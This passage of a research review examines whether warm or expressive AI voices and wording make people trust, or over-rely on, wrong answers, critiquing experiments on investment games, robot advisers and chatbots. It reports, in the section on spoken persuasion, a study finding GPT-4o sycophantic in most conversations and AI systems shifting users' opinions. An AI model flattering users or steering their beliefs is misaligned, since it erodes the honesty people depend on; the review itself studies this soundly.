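Torre and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A character who smiles while discussing how someone might survive on the moon may seem to be making light of the danger, particularly when only the human's life is at stake. If so, a cheerful voice might do better at recommending a restaurant. This would explain why the same tone raises trust in one experiment and lowers it in another. But neither study tested the idea directly by giving the same advice in serious and light-hearted settings, and Zhang and colleagues' tasks also differed in topic.

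In *An Experiment in Prosody and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Alvarado, Ward and Lameris built an AI player for a collaborative game. They tested four versions of it, with or without words and with or without appropriate prosody. The most important comparison was between monotone speech and speech with appropriate prosody. Players rated each version for trustworthiness and other qualities, and described the moments when their trust had gone up or down.

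In the players' judgement, prosody accounted for around 25% of the value of speech. For example, if they rated a silent partner 3 out of 10, a monotone one 6 and one with full speech 7, speech would add four points, and appropriate prosody would supply one of them. The figure is a share of what speech contributes, so it does not mean that prosody raised trust by 25%. The gain from prosody would be small if speech as a whole added little.

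Prosody's share of the benefit can also depend on whether it is added before or after the words. In the same example, a partner that conveyed tone without words might score 4.5, which is 1.5 points more than silence. Prosody would then seem to supply 37.5% of the benefit. The words may also convey some of the same information, such as urgency, so prosody adds less once they are there. Voice assistants nearly always use words, so the comparison with monotone speech is more relevant to them.

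Alvarado and colleagues found that the value of prosody varied considerably with players' preferences. Players found it especially important when the AI was warning, instructing or encouraging them. An urgent tone signals that a player should act now, and trusting such a warning more may be reasonable. A monotone voice sounds odd and may be harder to follow, so an improvement over it doesn't show that extra warmth would improve an ordinary neutral voice.

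### When trust ratings and behaviour differ

An early experiment with a virtual robot arm found that emotional sound can change what people say about a machine without visibly changing how they use it. In *Emotional Musical Prosody for the Enhancement of Trust in Robotic Arm Communication*, Savery, Zahray and Weinberg (2020) asked 46 people to make 80 predictions of the next number in a sequence. Before each prediction, the arm pointed to its own suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. After each answer, the arm reacted with a gesture of joy, shame, sadness or anger.

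Fifteen participants saw the gesture with a wordless phrase that a singer had recorded to express a similar emotion, 16 saw it with a single musical note, and the remaining 15 saw it in silence. In a survey at the end, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.71 with the sung phrases, 0.57 with the notes and 0.62 with silence. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.041). The groups did not differ significantly in how often people agreed with the robot's suggestions (p = 0.68).

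People's trust scores were also only weakly related to their behaviour. The correlation between trust and agreement was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But with only 46 people, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.4. Each group also had only 15 or 16 people, so the experiment was likely to detect a change in agreement only if it was very large, around one standard deviation.

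Timing may explain part of the gap. Savery and colleagues measured agreement over all 80 predictions, including the early ones, when people had heard few of the robot's reactions, but measured trust only once, at the end. People also saw the correct answer after every prediction, so they could judge the robot by its record, which was better evidence than its singing. Trust ratings may also partly measure liking, since someone who finds the robot charming may give it a higher score and still prefer their own guess.

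The table compares the effects of tone on trust ratings and on behaviour, including stated intentions.

| Study | People | Tone varied | Trust rating | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Liu | 53 | Angry, happy, neutral, sad | Slightly lower for angry | No significant effect on intention to follow advice |
| Torre and colleagues, face and voice | 597 | Smiling or neutral | Highest for smiling face with neutral voice | No overall effect on following advice |
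| Torre and colleagues, voice only | 78 | Smiling or neutral | No significant effect | No overall effect on following advice |
| Zhang, house search | 151 | High or low pitch | No clear effect, lower on average for high pitch | No significant effect on checking or accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, Mandarin voices | 36 | Authoritative, emotional, friendly and others | Mixed, often lower for factual claims | Large rise in choice of the target option |
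| Savery and colleagues | 46 | Sung phrases, single notes or silence | Higher for sung phrases | No significant effect on agreement |

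## Does the added trust survive when the machine is wrong?

The best evidence that the added trust survives comes from an investment game in which players gave about 20 pence more, out of £8, to a partner with a smiling voice, even when that partner kept cheating them. However, the voices were recordings of people, and the result looks weaker on closer analysis. Two experiments with robots that made mistakes compared natural and mechanical voices but did not vary emotion, and neither clearly shows that people over-relied on the more natural voice. No published experiment appears to have tested emotional and neutral tones with both right and wrong answers from an AI system.

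### A smiling partner who cheats

Torre, Goslin and White (2020), in *If your device could smile*, had people play the investment game with a virtual agent that spoke in a smiling or a neutral voice and behaved either generously or meanly. They found that people trusted the smiling voice more than the neutral one, even when there was clear evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. Torre's doctoral thesis (2017), *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

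Torre recruited 110 native speakers of British English, mostly young women at university, and analysed data from 108. They took part for course credit and played two 20-round games, each with a different agent. In every round, the player received a notional £8, heard the agent say a sentence about the game and decided how much to invest. The agent received three times the amount invested. A generous agent always returned more than the player had invested, and a mean one always returned less.

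Four women recorded the sentences, two with a standard southern English accent and two with a Birmingham accent. Each read them once in her usual voice and once sounding amused, with funny videos to help. The smiling recordings were slightly faster and higher in pitch, averaging 206 hertz compared with 191 for the neutral ones. Players later rated the smiling recordings 4.9 out of 7 for happiness and the neutral ones 3.44, so the difference in tone was easy to hear.

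| Agent's behaviour | Smiling voice | Neutral voice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | about £5.75 | about £5.56 | £0.19 |
| Mean | £3.41 | £3.20 | £0.21 |
| Both | £4.58 | £4.38 | £0.20 |

The lower two rows are Torre's averages. The top row follows from them if smiling and neutral voices were evenly split between generous and mean agents. Torre concluded that smiling mattered most when the agent was mean, because the difference was statistically significant with the mean agent (p = 0.036) but not with the generous one (p = 0.096). But the amounts suggest that the smile raised investment about equally for both agents. Players also distinguished generous agents from mean ones equally well with either voice, investing about £2.35 more in the generous agent. In signal-detection terms, the smile seems to have lowered players' threshold for trusting the agent without affecting their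 sensitivity to whether it was generous or mean.

Since the mean agent always returned less than the player had invested, the best response was to invest nothing. Players still gave the neutral voice 40% of their money, and the smile raised this to 43%, so nearly all the over-trust was present without the smile. If the agent had returned 60% of each investment, as the stingy partner did in Knight's experiment, the extra 21 pence invested because of the smile would have cost a player about 8 pence a round, or £1.68 over the game.

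However, people who invest in a mean agent don't always trust it. Players' investments in it fell during the first half of the game and then rose again, although its returns had not improved. Torre suggests that people were reluctant to give up on cooperation. They may have invested more hoping that the agent would return more. A traveller has no such reason to act on a wrong train time, because doing so won't make the assistant more accurate.

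The "emotions as social information" model predicts that smiling should have backfired. It holds that people interpret an emotion in light of the situation, so a partner who sounds amused while taking their money should seem to be enjoying their loss. Torre found no sign of this. Amusement might have sounded like a sincere offer to cooperate, or it might have put players in a better mood. The experiment did not measure mood, so it could not separate these information and mood accounts.

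### How firm is the result?

The main analysis covered 4,320 investments from only 216 games. It allowed for some people investing more than others overall, but apparently not for the same person playing one game more cautiously than the other. A player who kept investments low for a whole game would have contributed 20 similar amounts, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The follow-up test for mean agents went further, treating all 2,140 investments from 107 games as independent.

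The smiling voice's advantage with mean agents also came entirely from the standard accent. Players invested £3.27 in the smiling standard-accent voice and £2.84 in the neutral one, but £3.56 in both the smiling and neutral Birmingham voices. When Torre analysed the standard-accent games separately, using a method that allowed for differences between players, smiling had no significant effect. But that analysis used only half the data and compared different groups of people, so it could easily have missed a difference of this size.

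Because of a technical error, players heard one of the Birmingham women only as the generous agent and the other only as the mean one. Each woman recorded both tones, so the error doesn't directly favour the smiling voice. But it makes it impossible to tell whether players responded to a Birmingham agent's behaviour or to the particular woman they heard.

The game used human recordings, but a synthetic smile could plausibly have a similar effect, since listeners recognise happiness in good synthetic voices nearly as well as in human ones. The kind of failure is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to AI. The mean agent kept the money deliberately, so players had to judge its intentions, and a friendly tone is relevant to those. An assistant that gives the wrong train time has usually made a mistake. Its tone might still affect whether people believe it, but a game about cheating doesn't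 test that.

### Can a trustworthy voice make things worse?

Sounding trustworthy may also be a disadvantage for a machine that lets people down. In *Trust in artificial voices* (2018), Torre, Goslin and colleagues compared accents in two investment games and found that the preferred voice depended on how the agent behaved:

| Experiment | Accent | Invested in generous agent | Invested in mean agent | Gap |
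|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (44 people) | Standard southern | £6.34 | £2.14 | £4.20 |
| 1 (44 people) | Liverpool | £5.30 | £3.06 | £2.24 |
| 2 (108 people) | Standard southern | £5.81 | £3.05 | £2.76 |
| 2 (108 people) | Birmingham | £5.46 | £3.56 | £1.90 |

Torre and colleagues call this a congruency effect. British listeners tend to trust the standard accent more than the other two. They invest more when an agent with that accent behaves well, because it confirms their first impression, and punish it when it behaves badly, because they feel deceived. An agent with a Liverpool accent disappoints them less because they expected less of it. If this is right, a trustworthy voice could improve calibration, since players adjusted their investments to the agent's behaviour more sharply when it had the standard accent.

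In a third experiment, 120 people played an investment game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. It spoke either in a woman's recorded voice or in the same voice with the pitch flattened and a filter added to make it sound robotic. When the robot was generous, people tended to invest more in it if it had the robotic voice (p = 0.068). When it was mean, they invested more if it had the natural voice, but only in the second half of the game. These results fit the congruency effect only if the robotic voice had made the better first impression, and the paper contains no separate evidence that it had.

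The second experiment is almost certainly the smiling-voice experiment analysed differently, because the sample, the averages and the main test statistic are the same. The thesis reports that statistic for the combined effect of behaviour, accent and smiling, but the 2018 paper reports it for behaviour and accent alone. Given the mix-up over the Birmingham speakers, the reversal in this experiment might also reflect a preference for one of the two women. The first experiment is therefore the best evidence for a congruency effect, but it has a similar weakness because it used only one speaker for each accent.

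A smile and a prestigious accent seem to have affected trust differently. Players withdrew their trust from a mean agent with a standard accent, but were slightly more forgiving if it was smiling. Perhaps an accent sets an expectation at the start that the agent can then fail to meet, while an amused tone signals friendliness again in every round. This explanation is speculative. When a warm assistant makes mistakes, users may abandon it sooner than a neutral one or give it more chances, depending on which pattern applies.

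### Robots that give wrong advice

Becker, Braach and colleagues (2025) studied mistaken advice more directly in *Influence of Robots’ Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance*. Sixty-eight people played Battleship, a game of guessing where ships are hidden on a grid, while a robot repeatedly gave them incorrect advice. The robot had either a natural or a mechanical voice, both selected in an earlier test with 60 other people.

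Becker and colleagues seem to contradict themselves in their abstract. They write that people were more likely to rely on the natural voice despite repeated incorrect advice, but also that natural voices "might not lead to over-reliance". Their measures probably explain this. They used acceptance of the advice as an indicator of trust, and response time as an indicator of compliance. The natural voice affected compliance but had no direct effect on trust, so their evidence of greater reliance seems to come from how long people took to respond.

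Most researchers would count accepting advice as reliance, and by that measure the experiment showed no direct effect. Response times are harder to interpret. Someone who answers quickly may have thought less about whether the robot was right, or may have understood it sooner. Becker and colleagues report that natural voices were more intelligible, so the second explanation is a serious possibility. To establish over-reliance, they would need to show that people accepted more of the wrong advice when it came in the natural voice.

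In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, Romeo, Torre and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to guide a robot called Pepper through a maze to find a basket of treasure. Participants sat in another room and saw only what was in front of the robot. At each junction, Pepper recommended a direction and the participant chose which way to go. Those who finished before the robot's battery ran out received two supermarket vouchers instead of one.

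Pepper was programmed to recommend a dead end at certain junctions, including the first. After each mistake, it blamed its sensors, promised to do better or denied it was at fault. Half the participants heard Pepper's default voice, which is high, metallic and child-like. The others heard a modern synthetic voice that sounded like an adult woman.

Romeo and colleagues concluded that people followed the modern voice more often but rated the default voice as more trustworthy. Their own figures do not support either half of this conclusion. The table shows how many recommendations people followed:

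| Pepper's response to its mistakes | Default voice | Modern voice |
|---|---|---|
| Denied fault | 145 of 180 (81%) | 141 of 157 (90%) |
| Blamed its sensors | 147 of 167 (88%) | 161 of 185 (87%) |
| Promised to do better | 158 of 181 (87%) | 146 of 184 (79%) |
| All | 450 of 528 (85%) | 448 of 526 (85%) |

Overall, people followed the two voices equally often. The reported effect of the modern voice comes from a statistical model that let the effect differ between the three responses. As with Fan and Liu's label, the main coefficient seems to describe only the baseline group, in this case the people who heard denials. Their odds of following the voice were 8.8 (141/16) for the modern voice and 4.1 (145/35) for the default. The natural log of the ratio of these odds is 0.75, almost identical to the 0.76 that Romeo and colleagues report as the main effect of voice.

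The questionnaires also showed no overall difference between the voices. Participants rated the default voice particularly highly when it blamed the robot's sensors, but each combination of voice and response had only ten people. The maze study is therefore poor evidence that people say they trust one voice but act as if they trust another.

It is also hard to say that participants relied on Pepper too much. They kept following it at about the same rate after its second mistake, but only about one in eight of the directions they followed led to a dead end (113 of 898). They had no map and little chance of doing better on their own.

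Both robot studies varied how natural the voice sounded, which is different from how much emotion it expressed. Pepper's default voice, for example, sounded less natural than the modern voice, but Romeo and colleagues describe it as expressive, and its pitch varied about twice as much.

### Higher ratings, unchanged decisions

An experiment on medical advice shows a clearer split between ratings and behaviour. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to read descriptions of symptoms and choose one of three diagnoses. An AI adviser then agreed or disagreed with their choice, and they chose again. Everyone heard an expressive voice for four cases and a flat, machine-like one for the other four.

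The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and used the same words for both voices. They generated the expressive voice with ElevenLabs' v3 model and added breaths and hesitations such as "ähm" (the experiment was in German). They lowered the other voice's pitch and slowed it slightly. At the end, participants rated the expressive voice as warmer, more natural and more trustworthy, but no more competent.

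The choice of voice had no significant effect on participants' decisions. When the adviser disagreed with them, they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases. In the statistical model, this rate was about four percentage points higher for the expressive voice, but there were only 162 disagreements per voice, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly 11 points either way. The experiment rules out a very large effect on people's choices, but not a smaller one that would matter to a widely used service.

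The evidence on confidence is firmer. People's confidence rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale when the adviser agreed with them, and barely fell when it disagreed. This difference was almost the same for both voices, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Agreement can be dangerous when the user and the adviser are both wrong, because the user becomes surer of a mistake without changing their decision. An experiment that counted only changes of mind would miss this kind of over-trust. There was little sign here that an expressive voice made it worse.

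Several features of the experiment could explain why the higher ratings did not affect decisions. Participants rated the voices after hearing a sample of each again, which drew attention to the contrast, whereas while choosing a diagnosis they had the symptoms and the adviser's reasons to think about. The hesitations may also have made the expressive voice sound unsure, offsetting some of the benefit of its warmth. Listeners found both voices fairly artificial, so a more natural voice might have had more influence.

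Even if a voice affects trust, its effect on decisions can be hard to detect. If a warm tone made every answer more convincing by a tenth of a standard deviation, acceptance would rise from 50% to 54% for answers that people would otherwise accept half the time, and would hardly change for answers that nearly everyone accepts or rejects. Researchers would need about 2,500 independent decisions for each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point rise. They can therefore find a difference in trust ratings and no significant difference in behaviour even when the voice affects both.

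In Torre's study, a smiling voice raised both players' ratings of an agent and their investments in it, but it affected ratings more. Players rated the smiling agent's honesty and sincerity at 4.61 out of 7 and the neutral agent's at 4.09, a gap a third as large as the one between generous and mean agents (5.13 and 3.55). The smile's effect on investments was less than a tenth of the effect of the agent's behaviour. Players who had lost money to a smiling agent still described it in kinder terms, but they relied mostly on its record when deciding what to invest. Similarly, singing by Savery's robot arm raised trust ratings but not agreement with its suggestions.

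### When people don't find out

Players in the investment game saw the agent's returns after every round, which gave them a better guide than its voice. Users of an assistant often get no such feedback. Someone who asks about a historical date or a drug's side effects may never learn that the answer was wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people's reliance on hints from an unhelpful assistant fell from 29% to 4% over a series of questions when they learned the correct answers, but did not decline significantly when they got no feedback. People were somewhat discerning, since the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one, but they had no way of learning from their mistakes. A warm voice might have more influence when nothing contradicts the good impression it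 makes, so Torre's game could understate its effect on users who never discover the errors.

### The missing experiment

Several studies come close to testing whether an emotional voice makes people accept more wrong answers from AI. The Mandarin study by Zhang and colleagues used emotional and friendly synthetic voices but tested only false claims, taken from collections of political, climate and medical statements. It therefore can't show whether those voices make it harder for people to tell true claims from false ones.

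Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their adviser agreed and disagreed with people equally often, but the researchers did not count any diagnosis as correct, because they were not doctors and had not had a doctor check the cases. When someone switched to the adviser's diagnosis, the researchers could not tell whether this was over-reliance or good judgement.

*How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) has nearly the right design for this question. An artificial teammate gave either helpful or false clues in a puzzle about gems, in either a human or a robotic voice. Replacing those voices with an emotional and a neutral version of the same synthetic speaker would test tone directly. The test would be better still if each agent gave a mix of right and wrong clues, since few people would keep using an assistant that was always wrong.

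People in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) agreed more with a warmly worded text chatbot when its answers were wrong, which is some reason to expect a similar effect from a warm voice. But nobody has yet shown that a warm tone of voice does this when the words stay the same.

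## How much of the effect comes from tone rather than from the words or from having a voice at all?

If a traveller asks when the last train leaves, a plain chatbot might write "11.40", while a friendly voice assistant might say the time aloud, add "Great question!" and "Have a lovely trip!", and sound warm throughout. A traveller who believes the assistant more readily may be responding to the speech, the extra words or the tone.

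Researchers have tested speech and wording separately. Adding a synthetic voice to written answers made people rate the answers as more accurate, and warm wording in a text chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. No comparable study has tested tone of voice, so nobody knows how much it contributes.

### Adding a voice to written answers

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,165 American adults. Each clicked a button to ask a simulated chatbot 20 ready-made questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the same answers on the screen, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

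The people who heard the voice found the system more human-like and rated its answers as more accurate. The increase in rated accuracy was larger than average for health questions and smaller than average for questions about medications and careers. But the voice did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the system overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere.

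It also had no overall effect on perceived risk, which is less surprising. The question was how risky it would be if the system got the information wrong, and a wrong dose has the same consequences whether the patient reads it or hears it.

Cohn and colleagues did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so they could not tell whether the higher accuracy ratings were mistaken. Their result on checking is reassuring but limited, because people only said what they intended to do.

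The voice made the system seem more human-like without raising its trust ratings, even though people who saw the system as more human-like also tended to trust it more. Trusting people may be readier to see human qualities in a machine, or the voice's effect on trust may have been too small to detect. If seeming human-like does cause trust, the figures imply that the voice would have raised the odds of a higher trust rating by only about 10% to 20%, depending on how the statistical model coded the two groups.

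Making the voice more human does not seem to add much trust either. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed 785 people a three-minute video of a travel assistant helping a customer plan a holiday. The assistant had a real man's voice, the same voice with a robotic effect, or one of two synthetic voices of different quality. The voice affected how human-like the assistant seemed but had no significant effect on trust. However, the assistant always did its job well, which gave viewers a reason to trust it whatever it sounded like. The experiments in which robots gave wrong advice also found no clear evidence that people over-relied on natural voices.

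### Hearing an answer instead of reading it

Cohn's listeners could also read the answers, but smart speaker users usually can't. The University of Tübingen describes an experiment in which people received information about appendicitis. The information included a list of the most common symptoms, followed by the claim that about 80% of patients do not have the typical ones. People noticed contradictions like this less often when they heard them than when they read them.

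*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 556 and 666 people. Participants received short general-knowledge texts from a static encyclopedia page, a chatbot that typed out its answer, or a voice assistant, and rated how credible each text was. The wording was the same in all three formats. Half the texts were accurate, and the other half contained factual errors or internal contradictions.

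In both experiments, people rated accurate texts as more credible than inaccurate ones, but the gap was smaller when they listened to the voice than when they read the static page. In signal-detection terms, this looks like a loss of sensitivity. A lower threshold for judging a text credible would have raised the ratings of both kinds of text by about the same amount, unless the accurate texts were already near the top of the scale.

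The comparison with the typing chatbot is less clear:

| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and static page | Errors harder to spot with the voice (p < 0.001) | Errors harder to spot with the voice (p = 0.008) |
| Voice and typing chatbot | Errors harder to spot with the voice (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.665) |
| Typing chatbot and static page | No significant difference (p = 0.212) | Errors harder to spot with the chatbot (p = 0.029) |

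Some of the voice's apparent effect may therefore come from conversation. People normally assume that someone who answers their question is trying to tell the truth, and they may assume the same of a machine that replies. Participants felt the presence of an intelligent being at least as strongly with the typing chatbot (3.72 and 3.53 out of 7 in the two experiments) as with the voice (3.41 and 3.26), and much less with the static page (2.49 and 2.56).

 

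An experiment with text alone supports this explanation. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, people rated false health texts as more credible when the texts appeared as a conversation with a language model than as an online article. Posts in a discussion forum received the highest ratings overall.

Another possible cause is that listeners cannot reread, but Anderl and colleagues did not test this directly. Listeners found the information slightly harder to understand than readers did, so ease of understanding does not explain why the voice was more credible. Both groups reported about the same mental effort. A direct test would show some readers each sentence only once, at the speed of speech. If they missed as many errors as the listeners, the cause would be the inability to reread rather than the sound of a voice.

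Not every study finds that people trust speech more. In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues delivered health information from the same language model as text, as speech and through an animated or physical character, and people trusted the text most. *Trust perception in multimodal user interfaces* (2023), a summary of the project, reports a small sample of 20 people, each of whom tried all three versions. The result is compatible with Anderl's, because people can say they trust text more and still miss more errors when they listen.

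Speaking to an assistant may matter, as well as listening to it. In the pilot study *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Shi and Xue, 2026), people who worked with an AI by voice on tasks with fixed rules produced poorer results than those who typed. They gave the AI more fragmented instructions and seemed to think less carefully. Their trust also matched the quality of the work less well, though this difference was only a tendency. A friendlier tone need not be the cause, since people may plan a typed request more carefully than a spoken one.

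### Warm words without a voice

The clearest evidence on wording comes from a text chatbot. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of the suggestions were wrong. Roughly half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and offered to explore the topic further.

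The researchers wrote the warm answers by rephrasing the neutral ones, so both gave the same facts. The table shows how the warm chatbot changed people's choices. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high as with the neutral chatbot.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.05 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.93 | 0.057 |
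| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.347 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 1.20 | 0.225 |

Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.1 to 3.9.

Warmth had almost identical odds ratios for wrong and right answers, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise that its effect was statistically significant only when the chatbot was wrong. The simplest reading is that warm wording made people more willing to agree with anything the chatbot suggested. It would then increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance, like the expressive voice in the hypothetical experiment with 100 answers.

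More agreement with wrong answers did not clearly lead to fewer correct choices. Each question had three wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong suggestion could still choose one of the other two.

The estimate also depends on a questionable adjustment. The statistical model held constant people's trust in chatbots, their confidence in their own answers and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave all of these ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its warmth may have influenced the ratings. If the warm chatbot seemed more capable, for example, the adjustment would remove part of the effect of warmth. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups without this adjustment would avoid the problem.

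A browser extension recorded which websites participants visited. Many people had fixed habits, with 82 consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people visited ordinary websites, consulted other AI tools or asked the chatbot a follow-up question. However, the data are compatible with warmth multiplying the odds of visiting an ordinary website by anything from 0.1 to 3, so they can't show that warm wording leaves fact-checking unchanged.

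Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those saw it as a drawback. The researchers suggest that warmth affected the others without their noticing, although people may also leave out an influence that seems trivial or embarrassing.

Supportive wording may matter less when a mistake would be costly. Su, in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, asked 227 people to read a chatbot's advice about online security or wearing a mask, with the same advice worded either supportively or precisely. The supportive wording increased people's sense that the chatbot cared, but this feeling predicted following the advice only in the low-risk scenarios. Believing the chatbot was competent and reliable predicted it in all of them. The advice seeker's age could also explain the difference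 between risk levels, because she was in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk scenarios and a college student in the low-risk ones.

A single pronoun can change how accurate people think an answer is. Cohn's chatbot introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". With "I", people rated answers about medications as more accurate and answers about careers as less accurate, while the average over all topics did not change. A developer who rewrites a script to suit a warmer voice could easily introduce such effects and attribute them to the voice.

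### Tone and wording together

Developers usually change tone and wording together. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of such a change. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, using text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They had instructed the engaging voice to be more responsive and expressive.

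| Version | Average daily use | Emotional dependence compared with text, adjusted for time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes | |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes | 0.07 lower |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes | 0.11 lower |

People spent 42% longer with the engaging voice than with text. The increase was two-thirds as large with the neutral voice, so most of the extra time did not require an engaging manner. Some of it may just reflect that people can usually read an answer faster than they can listen to it.

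The results suggest that an engaging voice may protect people from emotional dependence, which is different from over-reliance. Someone might depend on an assistant for company and still check every train time it gives, or accept all its wrong answers without feeling attached to it. The trial measured dependence on a five-point scale that covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. It did not measure whether people believed false statements.

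Adjusting for time spent is another problem. Random assignment makes the three groups alike at the start, so a difference at the end is probably due to the version they used. But the version also affected how long people talked, so adjusting for that time can mislead in two ways.

Adjusting for usage time can remove part of the voice's effect. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, the extra dependence is a consequence of the voice. Fang and colleagues found that each additional minute of daily use was associated with about 0.10 more dependence. People with the engaging voice talked for 1.81 minutes longer than those with text, which would add 0.18. Their adjusted dependence was 0.11 lower than with text, so including the extra time would make it 0.07 higher. This rough calculation assumes that the coefficients are in scale points and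 minutes and that the extra time caused the dependence, but it shows that the adjustment could reverse the result.

Adjusting for time spent can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose keen users spend six minutes a day with any version, while casual users spend three minutes with text and six with the engaging voice. Among people who spend six minutes, the text group contains only keen users, but the engaging-voice group includes casual users too. If keen users are more prone to dependence, the engaging voice will appear to reduce dependence even if it has no effect on it.

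The researchers also took their starting measure of dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week. Adjusting for that measure could hide any effect that appeared in the first few days.

No analysis of this trial could isolate the effect of tone. Fang and colleagues state that their instructions changed both the vocal expression and the content of the replies. An engaging assistant might have asked more personal questions or offered more sympathy, and people might have talked longer for that reason. The comparison between text and the neutral voice doesn't isolate the effect of having a voice either, because the text version kept ChatGPT's default style while the researchers told the neutral voice to behave more professionally.

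### The argument itself

A voice may also change people's minds simply because it gives good reasons. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in spoken conversations about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 British participants rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after the experiment. Most talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views.

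The model moved people's opinions toward the position the researchers gave it to defend, although nobody had told it to persuade anyone. Compared with the control group, opinions fell by 0.96 points when that position was that feminism had not gone far enough, and rose by 0.38 points when it was the opposite. Opinions also fell by 0.37 points when the researchers gave the model no position to defend.

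Frantzi and colleagues also found sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement that leaves the user's view unchallenged, in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the model's instructions. Sycophancy was not associated with how opinions changed, but people in sycophantic conversations found the model more persuasive, felt better about the conversation and thought the model was closer to their own views. The expressive voice in the medical experiment similarly received better ratings without a detectable change in what people decided.

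This is weak evidence that flattery does not persuade. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. The margin of error was about half a point either way, more than the effect of arguing that feminism had gone too far. The test may also have missed a real effect. If the researchers analysed the opinion score itself, as in their main analysis, flattery that strengthened both arguments would have lowered the score in one group and raised it in the other, and the two changes could have cancelled out.

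The experiment had no text version and did not vary tone, so it does not show that the voice contributed to the persuasion. The researchers identified sycophancy from transcripts, so the sycophancy they found was in the words. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used both text and speech in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, and GPT-5 changed people's beliefs in both. But only 24 people took part by voice, and they could read a transcript as they listened. The researchers compared each format with a control group, not with the other format, so their results do not show which was more persuasive.

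Text can be highly persuasive without vocal tone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in 18,978 written conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, largely because they could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

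The slower pace of speech complicates any comparison between voice and text. In one minute, a spoken assistant may convey fewer facts than a user would read from a chatbot. A warm tone could make each argument more convincing while the slower pace reduces the number of arguments, and the two formats might then look equally persuasive. The comparison would fairly test the effect of tone only if both formats conveyed the same information.

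### Which causes have researchers isolated?

The table lists the clearest tests of each cause. One cause is the belief that a speaker is an AI, and in Fan and Liu's experiment this belief lowered trust.

| Cause | Clearest test | Result | Compared right and wrong information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a voice to text | Cohn and colleagues | Answers rated more accurate, no change in intention to check | No |
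| Hearing instead of reading | Anderl and colleagues | Errors harder to spot than on a static page | Yes, using ratings |
| Warm wording | Yazan and colleagues | More agreement with wrong answers, probably also with right ones | Yes, using choices |
| The label "AI" | Fan and Liu | Lower trust | No |
| Expressive voice, same advice | Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Higher trust ratings, no significant change in decisions | No |

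Researchers have isolated the effects of an added voice, warm wording and the label, each for a limited set of outcomes, but not the effect of tone on belief in wrong answers. They also haven't established how tone and wording work together. In Zhang's house-search experiment, enthusiastic words went with higher trust only in the low-pitched voice. The difference was not significant, but the pattern is plausible, since "Have a lovely trip!" can sound sarcastic in the wrong tone.

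If tone and wording interact, tone has no fixed share of the effect. Suppose warm words alone made people accept 5 more wrong answers in 100, a warm tone alone also added 5, and the two together added 20. Ten of the 20 would come from the combination, so they couldn't be attributed to tone or wording separately. The share that comes from having a voice is also hard to define, because every voice has some tone, and an experiment can make that tone neutral but can't remove it.

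## How well does human voice perception predict trust in a machine?

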